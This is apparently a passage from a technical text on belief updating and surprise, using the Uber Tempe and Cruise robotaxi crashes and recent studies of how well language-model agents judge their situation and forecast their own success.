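- P(o | b, a) is the overall probability of the observation, given the old belief. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

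Suppose the car puts the probability that the pedestrian is at the kerb at 100%. It updates every half-second, and its model gives someone at the kerb a 10% chance of stepping into the road in that time. Its detector reports "in the road" for 80% of people who are in the road and for 5% of people at the kerb. At the next update, the detector reports "in the road".

Predicted probability of road = 1 × 0.1 = 0.1

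Probability of the report = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.125

New probability of road = 0.08 / 0.125 = 0.64

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. If this assumption holds and the rules are right, the belief contains everything useful from past observations, so the car can delete its old camera images as long as it keeps the belief.

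### When the rules of change are wrong

In this example, the car has a different rule about stepping out, and the detector reports "in the road" three times in a row. We also assume that someone in the road has a 90% chance of still being there half a second later.

| Assumed chance of stepping out | Belief in "road" after one, two and three reports | Surprise at each report, in bits |
|---|---|---|
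| 10% | 64%, 96%, 99% | 3.0, 1.0, 0.5 |
| 0.1% | 2%, 20%, 78% | 4.3, 4.0, 2.4 |
| 0 | 0%, 0%, 0% | 4.3, 4.3, 4.3 |

If the rule gives stepping out a very low probability, the car needs about a second longer to reach the same conclusion, and at 30 mph it travels 13 metres in that second. If the probability is zero, the car will never reach that conclusion, however many reports it receives.

The last column shows how the car could find out that something is wrong. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the system had given to what it then observed:

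Surprise = −log₂ P(o | b, a)

An observation with a probability of one half carries 1 bit of surprise, and each halving of the probability adds another bit. The probability in the formula is the total that Bayes' rule divides by, so the system has already calculated it. The dead signal had a probability of one in 950 under the car's three hypotheses combined, so its surprise was 9.9 bits.

A surprise score has to be compared with a baseline. If the pedestrian stays at the kerb, surprise still averages 0.29 bits per update because the detector occasionally makes false reports. A single report of 4.3 bits proves little, since false reports occur in one update out of 20, or about every ten seconds. Three in a row should happen by chance about once in 8,000 sets of three. Waiting for the third report makes the alarm far more trustworthy, but delays the car's response by another second.

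High surprise also doesn't show which assumption is wrong. People may in fact step out here, or a reflection in a puddle may be causing a false detection in every frame. The car should brake for people and ignore false detections, but it needs a different sensor to tell them apart. Surprise can't reveal an unobserved change either. While the cyclist is behind the van, the car can be badly wrong about the cyclist's position without receiving any evidence against its prediction.

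### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct what the software had done. The car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, was travelling at about 44 mph. Its radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, as she was crossing from the left towards the car's lane. The system reported no sensor failures.

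| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
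| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

At the level of perception, the software located an object but never labelled it a pedestrian. The error then spread to comprehension, because the software used the label to give each object a goal, and projection failed as a result. The software generally gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane, but it gave an object labelled "other" no goal and treated it as stationary.

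Each time the software changed the object's label, it also disregarded the object's tracking history. The woman entered the lane next to the car's about 3.9 seconds before impact, and by 1.5 seconds before impact she was partly in the car's own lane. A straight line through her past positions would have led into the car's path, but the software kept starting again from a single position. In terms of the belief update, it discarded b(s) each time it reclassified her.

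The software's rules for predicting how people would move were wrong too. Uber's design did not give pedestrians the goal of crossing the road unless they were at a crosswalk, although the software could predict such a crossing from a person's speed if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian for long enough. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its staff knew about jaywalking because the company trained its operators to expect it.

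A monitor could have used the unstable labels as evidence that the classifier couldn't be trusted on this object, whatever it was, because a solid object doesn't turn from a vehicle into a bicycle. The label had already switched several times by 2.7 seconds before impact, when there was still time to stop. NTSB calculated that maximum braking would have stopped the car short of the woman if it had begun by about 2.1 seconds before impact, which was 3.5 seconds after the first detection.

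Failed predictions could also have been a warning. At 2.5 seconds, the software predicted that a bicycle would continue along the next lane, but one second later the object was partly in the car's lane. Registering this with a surprise score would have required comparing the new position with the old prediction, but the software treated a relabelled object as new and so had no earlier prediction for it.

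The software did detect an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second in such cases, so that false alarms would not cause violent manoeuvres, and relied on the human operator to intervene. The operator, who had been streaming a television show, looked up about a second before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

A monitor that reacts to every unstable label would also raise false alarms. After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay and told investigators that false alarms had not increased, though its cars were by then driving at no more than 25 mph. It also changed the software to keep an object's history when the label changes, and to allow for jaywalkers. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through the revised software, which identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds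 before the original time of impact and would have begun braking more than 4 seconds before it. The revised software contained other improvements, so the replay can't show how much of the gain came from keeping the history.

The car also had Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists and might have helped. Uber had it switch off whenever the experimental system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to rank commands from both. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had designed its system separately from Uber's, so there was less reason to expect both to miss the same things.

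### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi ran over her and stopped, then pulled towards the side of the road, dragging her about 6 metres.

Cruise commissioned an investigation, which produced Quinn Emanuel's *Report to the Boards of Directors of Cruise LLC* (2024) and a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) builds a single timeline from the two.

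| Seconds from the taxi's impact | What the taxi had data on | What its software did |
|---|---|---|
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision | Did not consider a collision between them |
| −2.0 | The Nissan had hit the pedestrian 0.9 seconds earlier, in view of a camera | Stopped tracking her, then picked her up only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She entered the taxi's lane 6.6 metres ahead | Sped up slightly |
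| 0 | The front bumper hit her | Recorded a side impact |
| 1.83 | A side camera showed her feet and lower legs | Began to pull over |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel was spinning | Detected a loss of traction |

Wrongly recording a side impact was the software's most important error of comprehension. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software chose its response to a collision partly by where the car had been hit. In many cases the car was to pull over, and in others to stay put. Because the software had recorded a side impact, it chose to pull over. When Cruise published the investigation's findings, it disclosed that a map error had also contributed, because the software failed to recognise that the taxi was already in the outermost lane.

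The taxi's software braked because something that might be a person was in the road directly ahead, but moments later it recorded a side impact. A monitor that compared these two conclusions could have flagged the conflict before the car moved again, only a twentieth of a second after stopping.

Koopman calls another failure the "vanishing pedestrian", because the taxi behaved as if it had forgotten that she was nearby. When a sensor loses sight of someone, a proper belief update spreads the probability over the places that person could have reached and keeps the total at 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the taxi assigns a 70% chance to her being somewhere its sensors cover and a 30% chance to her being in a blind area close to or under the taxi. If she were somewhere the sensors cover, they would find her 90% of the time, but they find nobody.

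Probability of the blind area = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.81

Failing to find her should therefore have made the car much more worried about the ground beneath it.

One form of monitoring did work. The trapped pedestrian resisted the car's motion and made the front wheel slip. The software detected that the car was not moving normally, entered a degraded mode and slowed the car to a stop. It did not identify why the wheel was slipping, but without this check the car might have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

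Accounts of the crash differ on whether the taxi could have avoided hitting her. Cruise described the impact as unavoidable, but Koopman cites Exponent's finding that braking the moment she entered the lane would have prevented any contact. Both accounts depend on a partly redacted analysis that Cruise paid for. Exponent's finding is more credible because it is unfavourable to Cruise.

*Metacognitive AI* (Wei, Shakarian and colleagues, 2024) classifies the dragging as a failure of reasoning, meaning how a system combines information into a decision. That fits the decision to pull over, but the software had lost track of the pedestrian before the impact, so it was reasoning from poor information.

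The right warning signs are easier to choose after a crash than before one. Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 to 100 million miles. A monitor has to run without raising an alarm for nearly all of those miles, or engineers will be tempted to suppress it, as Uber did with hard braking.

### Perception, comprehension and projection in language models

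Some tests of language models follow Endsley's three levels directly. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes SA-Bench, which covers perception of the environment, comprehension of the situation and projection of the future. Under the same heading, the paper lists a test of models' awareness of their own circumstances. *WGSR-Bench* (2025) adapts the three levels to wargames, where a model has to recognise terrain and forces, work out how they depend on one another, and assess threats across the whole battlefield.

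*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tests leading models on elementary tasks in text and images. Models from several companies fail some of these tasks, although people find them straightforward.

The test is designed to measure consistency. Many tests report pass@k, which counts a question as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. *Humanity's First Exam* uses pass^k, which requires all k to succeed, and extends it to close variants of each question. The difference can be large. For a model with a 90% chance of success on each independent attempt:

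pass@3 = 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999

pass^3 = 0.9³ = 0.729

The stricter measure suits a changing situation better, because the system has to interpret nearly the same scene many times. Uber's software reclassified the same woman every fraction of a second, and each time the label changed, it lost her tracking history.

*HumanSightBench* (2026) found that models' visual abilities are imperfect and uneven. Before an update added OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, all eight models had failed 461 of the benchmark's 2,876 items (16%) in all three runs. Astra came first outright in 11 of 21 abilities but trailed Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max in some others, including colour perception. An overall score is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will notice the detail that matters in a given situation.

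The causes of failure are more informative for comprehension and projection. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failed first attempts at intuitive visual questions by cause. Visual perception accounted for 53% of them and latent inference, which concerns facts the image does not directly show, for 41%. Only 5% were failures of abstract reasoning. The largest single causes were missing a decisive visual cue (21%) and misidentifying an object, person or role (20%). These percentages are shares of the failures, so they don't show how often a model would go wrong on an ordinary street. Where five or more models failed a task, a median of 80% of them did so for the same reason, so a second model checking the first would often miss such errors.

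With video, a model must also update its understanding as the situation changes. *SAW-Bench*, a test from February 2026, uses video filmed from the viewpoint of a moving observer, and even the best model scored well below people. Open-source models tended to rely on a few key frames, usually the first and last, whereas proprietary models more often tracked the observer's viewpoint throughout. A model given written captions instead of the video lost information about changes of viewpoint, orientation and the order of events. A car that compares only the first and last frames might find the junction unchanged and miss the cyclist who went behind the van between those frames.

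### Observations that go out of date

Agents built on language models usually keep a running transcript of their task. If an agent reads at nine o'clock that a road is open, that sentence is still in the transcript at ten, word for word. A belief update would have weakened it in the meantime. Suppose there is a 2% chance each minute that the road closes, and that it stays closed once shut:

Probability that it is still open after 30 minutes = 0.98³⁰ = 0.55

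Probability that it is still open after 60 minutes = 0.98⁶⁰ = 0.30

To follow a changing situation, the agent needs the time of each observation and an estimate of how quickly that kind of fact changes. For example, street names stay accurate for decades, while traffic reports go out of date within minutes. If the transcript contains neither the time nor the estimate, the agent has to supply them from general knowledge.

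Surprise can alert an agent to a change only if the agent looks again or its action fails. Suppose an agent reads a shared document, a colleague edits it, and the agent then saves its own version over the edited one. The save erases the colleague's edits but produces no error, so the agent doesn't notice that the document had changed.

*Situation Perception* (Yuan and Chua, 2026) proposes a design that checks for change at every step. The system compresses experience into memory, then estimates the current situation from that memory, the latest input and its goal. It simulates the outcome of each available action, chooses one, and compares the situation it predicted with the one that results. The mismatch, which is related to surprise, is used to revise the system's memory, its estimate of the situation, its predictions and how it chooses actions.

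Yuan and Chua propose a test using a video game in which water is dangerous on one level and safe on the next. A system that follows the situation should stop avoiding water on the second level, while one that has memorised a pattern will continue to avoid it. As an example of the second outcome, Wei and colleagues describe systems trained by reinforcement learning that needed retraining after slight changes to their environment. Yuan and Chua argue for a research programme and report no experiments, so their paper doesn't establish how current agents would do on the test.

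Better memory helps a system follow a changing situation. Yuan and Chua describe MemoryWAM, a 2026 system that maintains a stable picture over thousands of steps by storing detailed frames at the boundaries between events and a compressed summary of everything else. But a stable picture is useful only while it matches the world. If a road closes between two stored frames, even a system with excellent memory will still have the road recorded as open.

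### Does projection need causal understanding?

In 2022, Endsley's National Academies committee claimed that projection requires causal models. It observed that machine learning systems of the time generally performed only simple parts of a task, such as sorting images into categories. That description is out of date, since the models in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* answer questions about motion, intent and consequences. But Yuan and Chua make a similar criticism of current language models, arguing that a model can describe a falling apple without having an internal simulator that constrains what it does next.

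The argument depends on the difference between what usually follows an event and what an action would cause. Suppose a car learns from records of 1,000 pedestrians at the kerb, in which human drivers mostly slowed for those leaning forward.

| | Driver slowed | Driver did not slow |
|---|---|---|
| Leaning forward | 180, of whom 126 stepped out | 20, of whom 14 stepped out |
| Not leaning | 80, of whom 4 stepped out | 720, of whom 36 stepped out |
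| All | 260, of whom 130 stepped out (50%) | 740, of whom 50 stepped out (7%) |

A program that learns only from the bottom row will predict a 50% chance of someone stepping out if the car slows, and 7% if it doesn't. If its aim is to keep people out of the road, it will decide not to slow. Yet slowing made no difference in these records. Whatever the driver did, 70% of those leaning forward stepped out, and 5% of the others. If the car slowed for everyone, the figure would be:

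P(steps out | do(slow)) = 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.18

The "do" marks an action the system chooses rather than one it observes. The committee was right that projection for planning needs this kind of probability.

A system does not necessarily need to reason explicitly about causes. A program that could see whether each pedestrian was leaning would make correct predictions from the upper rows, so better perception removes the error in this example. Systems that learn by acting can also learn the effects of their actions directly. Yuan and Chua themselves cite MuZero and DreamerV2, which plan inside learned models of their environments, and a newer model, X-Foresight, which predicts how particular actions change what happens next. It is therefore wrong to say flatly that AI lacks causal models. It is harder to determine whether such models cover the interactions that matter on a real street.

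The answer differs between the two crashes. Uber's software needed to keep an object's history when the object's label changed, and to allow for jaywalking. The company added both without giving the car any general understanding of causes. Cruise's software had the paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian, but it did not account for a possible collision between them or for where the impact would throw her. Some Cruise staff thought it unrealistic to expect the car to track her through such an event. Koopman replies that a collision in the next lane was reason enough to treat what came next as unpredictable, so the car didn't need to foresee her exact path.

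## Predicting success at a task before and during it

Before a driverless taxi enters a district without power, its software could estimate whether it will get through without help. Suppose the route has 20 dead traffic signals, and the car handles each one correctly with probability 0.98. If its errors are independent, the chance of a faultless trip is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. But if the 2% chance of error comes from one uncertainty shared by all the signals, such as whether the car has the right traffic rule for this city, the chance of a faultless trip is 0.98. Even perfectly calibrated confidence at each signal is therefore not enough to estimate the chance of a faultless trip, which also depends on how the errors are related.

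The trip also depends on conditions the car hasn't met yet, such as a closed bridge, and on equipment outside its software, such as the link to a remote operator. Some errors won't matter, because a car that takes a wrong turn can usually turn round. Agents built on language models face the same complications when they repair software or search the web. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, define the quantity such an agent has to estimate as

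P(an agent built on model M succeeds at task t | I)

where I is the information available at the time. Before the work starts, I contains the task description and perhaps the files involved. Later it also contains a record of everything the agent has done, so one would expect the estimate to improve along the way.

Some tasks are impossible for any agent because a file is missing or two requirements conflict. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) treats recognising this as a separate judgement about what the task permits. In its baseline test on command-line tasks, the agent recognised such obstacles in 84.4% of cases. It met a stricter standard, which also required it to act on its judgement and respond properly when challenged, in only 40.6%.

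### Forecasting 1,140 coding tasks

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut began with short tasks. They showed models 1,140 Python problems from the BigCodeBench test and asked for the probability of solving each one in a single attempt. They told the models not to solve the problem yet, and warned that a failure after a confident prediction would have serious consequences. Each model then attempted the problems in a separate step. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise have solved a problem before estimating its chances.

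Every model tested, from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families, overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at separating the problems they would solve from those they wouldn't. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell and AUROC tended to rise with general ability. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend, and several of them had a higher AUROC than most of the Claude models.

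### Nine contracts at a dollar each

In Barkan and colleagues' second experiment, a model acted as a software contractor and received nine offers in turn, each for solving one BigCodeBench problem. For each offer, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it earned $1 for correct code and lost $1 for incorrect code. The earlier offers, decisions and results stayed in the conversation, so the model could learn from them.

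The researchers drew the contracts from 271 problems that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. They used each of the 512 possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable problems once, so a model that accepted every contract would break even. A model with perfect foresight would accept half the contracts and earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

Experience helped some models much more than others. GPT-4.1's predictions barely changed over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. Its AUROC did not, so it had become more selective without getting better at distinguishing problems it could solve from those it couldn't. Being more selective can raise profit even if discrimination doesn't improve. For example, if a model accepts only the half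 of the contracts it is most confident about, and 65% of those are solvable, its average profit per offer is 0.5 × (0.65 − 0.35) = 0.15 dollars, compared with zero if it accepts them all.

No model fully corrected its overconfidence. After eight contracts, every model still predicted a success rate above 50%, even though it could not solve half the problems. The instructions had said that accepting a contract and failing was a sign of overconfidence.

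The choice of problems limits what the experiment can show about self-knowledge, because a model could do well just by recognising code that is hard for every model.

### Rational decisions from inflated estimates

A contractor who cares only about average profit should accept any contract with a success probability above 0.5. Barkan and colleagues found that each model's decisions did follow a threshold quite consistently, but a higher one. They then worked out how much each model valued money. At the threshold p, an agent with wealth w is indifferent between accepting and declining:

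p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

Here u is the utility, or subjective value, of a given amount of wealth. Setting u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 fixes the scale. If a model with no profit or loss so far has a threshold of 0.7, then 0.7 + 0.3 × u(−1) = 0, so u(−1) is about −2.33. For that model, losing a dollar weighs about 2.33 times as much as gaining one.

All the models were averse to risk in this sense, which explains why a small loss of confidence changed their behaviour so much. If a model gives most contracts about an 80% chance of success and accepts only those above 75%, a ten-point drop in its estimates would make it decline most of them. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their own estimates, and that the inflated estimates caused the poor results.

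The evidence for rationality is weaker than it appears. The second test was whether utility rises with wealth, but the equation guarantees this for any thresholds between 0 and 1, so only the consistency of the thresholds counts as evidence. The models also wrote their estimate and then their decision in a single reply, so a model may match its decision to the number it has just written without that number having guided any earlier deliberation. Still, the result shows that a model's stated confidence and its choices can agree, so better estimates could lead to better choices in a setting like this.

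### Confidence after each tool call

To study multi-step work, Barkan and colleagues used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent has to fix a reported problem in an existing software project. Ten models, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, could make up to 70 tool calls per task. Each model estimated its chance of eventual success after every call, and again after submitting its work. The researchers told the models that the accuracy of these estimates mattered more than solving the task.

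Most models' forecasts did not improve as the models became familiar with each task, although the researchers had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident. Discrimination was significantly better after submission than after the first tool call in only four of the ten models.

The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early in the task, then fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve, which at first separated those tasks from the rest. Their confidence on tasks they would fail then slowly rose too, and the gap closed. Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than those that didn't, although this comparison covers only GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

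### Estimates before, during and after harder work

Kaddour and colleagues used 100 harder software tasks from SWE-bench Pro, whose solutions changed an average of 107 lines across four files. One agent attempted each task, and separate agents built on the same model estimated its chance of success. The first estimator could read the project before work began but couldn't run any code. The second read the record of the work when it was 25%, 50% and 75% complete. The third reviewed the finished code, and the fourth reviewed it with instructions to look for bugs.

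| Model | True success rate | Predicted before | Predicted after | Predicted after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

The predictions were also poor at separating successes from failures. The next table gives the AUROC for each, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets where the paper's discussion includes them.

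| Model | Before | After | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

The intervals are wide because each model solved only 22 to 35 tasks. Nearly all the intervals include 0.5, so most of these scores are compatible with guessing.

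For all three models, the estimate made before the work distinguished successes from failures slightly better than the ordinary review afterwards. None of the differences is statistically significant, but the direction is surprising because the reviewer could see the code. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. One agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The first estimator gave it a 45% chance of success because the agent would need to know the exact name of an internal setting. The reviewer saw a tidy solution and raised the figure to 82%, but the solution failed.

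The estimators' average predicted chance of success fell between the 25% and 75% marks of the work, from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude, which left Claude underconfident by ten points. GPT's average moved much closer to its true success rate, but its AUROC stayed around 0.53 because its confidence fell about as much on the runs that would succeed as on those that would fail. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on the successful runs. Gemini may be an exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, but with 22 successes this could easily be chance.

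An operator who stopped every run in which confidence dropped would therefore have stopped many that would have succeeded. GPT and Claude had become better calibrated without getting better at distinguishing successful runs from failed ones, as with the relabelled scores in the car's log.

### Asking the model to look for bugs

The instruction to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. In one task, an agent had to make a library catalogue return an extra identifier. The ordinary reviewer approved a one-line change and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer followed the data further, correctly found that a later function would drop the identifier, and gave the change a 25% chance.

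Instructing a reviewer to search for bugs can lower its estimates of success without helping it distinguish successful work from failed work. To separate the two effects, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the estimates fell on each kind of work. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on successes and 12 on failures, so the instruction lowered them without making the model better at distinguishing the two. Statistically recalibrating the estimates from the ordinary review reduced GPT's calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search, but predicting 35% for every task would do about as well as the recalibrated estimates.

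For the other two models, the estimates fell more on failures than on successes. Gemini's fell 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, while Claude's fell 16 and 8. This suggests that the search found real faults, though with 100 tasks neither difference is statistically significant. The bug-hunting review also cost more, at $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

Agreement between models was a poor substitute for a better review. Before starting work, all three models predicted the same outcome on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. The models were nearly always optimistic together. When instructed to look for bugs, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those.

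### Hard tasks and failing runs

An estimate can distinguish easy tasks from hard ones without revealing whether a particular attempt is going wrong. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, illustrate this with two tasks from Django, a widely used web framework. The same agent tried each task ten times, solving one nine times and the other once. Suppose a monitor never looks at the attempts and always gives the first task a 0.1 chance of failure and the second 0.9:

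| Task | Predicted chance of failure | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.1 | 1 | 9 |
| Hard | 0.9 | 9 | 1 |

There are 10 failures and 10 successes, which make 100 pairs. The failure has the higher score in 9 × 9 = 81 of them, and 18 are ties:

AUROC = (81 + 18 × ½) / 100 = 0.90

Within either task, every run has the same score, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. This monitor would help an operator decide which task to give to a stronger model, but not whether to stop a run already under way.

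In the large collections of runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed, more than 99.93% of the pairs used to calculate the usual AUROC compared different tasks or different agents. A predictor that used only each agent's failure rate on each task scored up to 0.945. When they compared runs of the same task by the same agent, early monitors scored between 0.50, which is chance level, and 0.55. The signal was stronger later in the run and clearer for weaker agents. In simulations with a fixed computing budget, stopping runs early was worthwhile only once the within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93. Using predicted difficulty to allocate computation among tasks worked better.

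Barkan and colleagues' AUROCs compare different tasks, so they may largely measure recognition of difficulty. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports AUROCs both between tasks and between attempts at the same task, for small Qwen agents doing household tasks in a text-based simulation. Over the first steps, the untrained agents' confidence had a between-task AUROC of about 0.83. Between attempts at the same task, the AUROC for their confidence at the first step was 0.53 for one agent and 0.40 for the other. Over all steps it was 0.65 for both, but counting steps did better (0.75 and 0.68), since successful and failed attempts tend to differ in length.

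In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) used probes on the hidden states of three small models to predict success at command-line, database and Python tasks. The probes predicted it better than signals from the models' output did. However, hidden states can carry information about a task's difficulty as well as about the state of a run. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues held the task fixed, the probes they tested were also weak early in a run.

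Agents change course, which is part of the problem with early forecasts. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) had five open-weight models rate their confidence at every step of long research questions. The average AUROC of stated confidence was about 0.60 halfway through and still below 0.70 at the 90% mark, then jumped to 0.85 at the end. Recognising difficult questions at the outset can't explain that jump, since each question was just as difficult at the halfway point.

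In one example from Li and colleagues, an agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, with 70% confidence. It then tried the Nobel Prize clue and combined the two. Its confidence had fallen to 55% when it found the right man, Francis L. Bartels, and rose to 95% after two checks. The early ratings were for lines of search that the agent soon abandoned. On BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts, at least 87% of runs included such a switch. Li and colleagues found that using the final rating to decide whether to start again worked better than intervening midway.

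### Effort and ability as predictors

All these experiments asked for a probability of success. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) used other questions, taken from psychological research on how people appraise a situation. Twelve models worked through 38 kinds of task, including coding, mathematics, translation and inferring people's intentions. After each answer, the model rated its effort, understanding and ability from 1 to 10, along with three items about feelings, such as pleasantness, and finally its confidence.

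Ratings of effort and ability usually predicted failure better than confidence did. The best single rating for each model raised AUROC by about 7 to 10 percentage points over confidence alone, though choosing that rating after seeing the results slightly exaggerates the gain. Effort also added more information to confidence than any other rating, and it was less over-optimistic. Ratings related to feelings added almost nothing on their own.

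Effort ratings were most informative on reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence ratings worked better for recalling facts. This makes sense if a model's effort rating partly reflects the length and difficulty of the reasoning it has just produced, since recalling a fact takes one short step whether or not the answer is right. Bhattacharyya and colleagues treat the ratings only as predictors of errors and don't claim that they come from introspection.

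They also found that asking about effort and ability before a task gave more reliable guidance on which tasks to attempt. Each task had a single answer, so the result may not apply to an agent that will spend an hour changing software. A driver can rate how hard a junction was after crossing it, but can't rate in advance the effort of dealing with a closed bridge they don't know about.

### Agents in late 2026

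The models in Barkan's and Kaddour's experiments are now old. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer ones in November 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, as agents in simulated homes. The 100 tasks ranged from simple movements to sequences such as washing one's face, then eating bread. In about half the runs, the simulator interfered, for example by making the agent drop what it was holding. At each stage, the agent listed the requirements it expected to have met by the end and estimated the probability that its list was exactly right.

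The probabilities given before starting a task had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.87, well above those of Kaddour's three models. This doesn't show that newer models are better at judging their own abilities, because the tasks differed. These ranged from waving a hand to cleaning a stain and then sitting down, so an agent could score well by recognising which tasks were harder, while Kaddour's all came from one hard test.

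All eight models remained overconfident. Their forecasts moved towards the true outcome as they worked, but they still overestimated how much they had achieved when the task was over. Calibration error at that point ranged from 9% to 35% across the models.

Many of the errors came from misjudging the current state of the task. Late in the run, the agents' estimates of their current progress were 11 to 22 percentage points too high. They often reported progress when nothing relevant had changed, and failed to notice when they lost progress they had already made. One agent dropped its bread, saw that its hand was empty and concluded that it had eaten the bread, although the bread was in view on the floor. Another dropped a mop and reported with 99% confidence that nothing had changed.

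After wrongly reporting progress, the agents became more confident about the final result, though by less than after real progress. Their predictions of success were worse because they had misjudged their situation, and a better-calibrated forecasting method alone would not have corrected that mistake. The more capable models in a family weren't always better at this. Claude Haiku 5.5 beat Sonnet 5.5 both at the tasks and at judging them.

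### Where a model's picture of itself comes from

*LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) reports quick tests from December 2026 that suggest models can also underestimate their abilities. Recent models guessed too low when asked to estimate their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Claude Fable 5.2 and the much smaller Haiku 5.5 gave themselves similar scores.

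Without a system prompt, the hidden instructions that normally tell a chatbot its name, the models identified their family correctly but also failed to identify their tier or version. They barely changed their estimates when they had web access and could write code to test their own abilities. They made most of these small changes because they worked out when their training data ended and inferred that they must have been released later.

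Variengien's explanation is that models build their self-models mainly from outside evidence, especially text about earlier systems. A new model's training data describe what older models could do but can't include reviews of the new one. Reinforcement learning then gives it practice on huge numbers of difficult tasks but apparently leaves it with no usable record of how well it did. The post *who do llms self identify as*, which covers 190 models, raises the similar possibility that a model infers it is Claude because so much of its training text sounds like Claude.

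The explanation fits the results on identity well. It fits the results on capability less well, because a model unfamiliar with the index might also guess too low. It also doesn't explain why the household agents overestimated themselves. If text about weaker predecessors set every expectation, these agents should have been pessimistic.

The two findings can both be true, because a model's rank among other models is a different thing to judge from its ability to do a particular task. A simpler explanation is that errors may change direction between generations because success rates rise while confidence stays the same. Suppose every model estimates a 75% chance of success on each task in a set. An older model that solves 35% of the tasks is overconfident by 40 points, and a newer one that solves 85% is underconfident by 10, although neither model's estimates distinguish the tasks it will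 solve from those it will fail.

Of these findings, the amount of overconfidence is therefore the most closely tied to a model's generation and the difficulty of the test. The AUROC of Barkan's Claude models also tended to rise, which indicates some improvement in distinguishing the tasks they would complete from those they would fail. Changes in confidence during a task are harder to link to a model's generation. Barkan's Sonnet models grew more confident as they worked and Kaddour's Opus 4.5 grew less confident, but Barkan asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour asked a second agent to look for signs of trouble.

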